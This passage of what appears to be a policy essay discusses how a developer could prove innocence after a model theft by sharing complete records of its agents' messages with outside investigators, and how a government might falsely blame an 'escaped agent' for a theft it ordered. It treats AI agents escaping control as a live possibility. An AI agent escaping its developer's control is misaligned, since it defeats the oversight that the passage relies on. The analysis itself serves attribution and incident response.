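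A developer has one advantage over an intelligence agency in proving its innocence, because it can keep complete records of what its agents did. METR could study the agents' messages to each other, and a government that wanted to reassure a rival could let outside investigators do something similar. The investigators might learn a good deal about an unreleased model, so the company would have reason to resist. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September would be a natural place to make the offer, provided the company found out what had happened and told its government before the other side responded.

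A government that had ordered a theft could also falsely blame an escaped agent, and every genuine accident would make that story more believable. The victim might suspect a lie but accept it anyway, since an accident is much easier to forgive in public than an attack. If it kept losing its best models in the same way, though, it would probably stop accepting the explanation.
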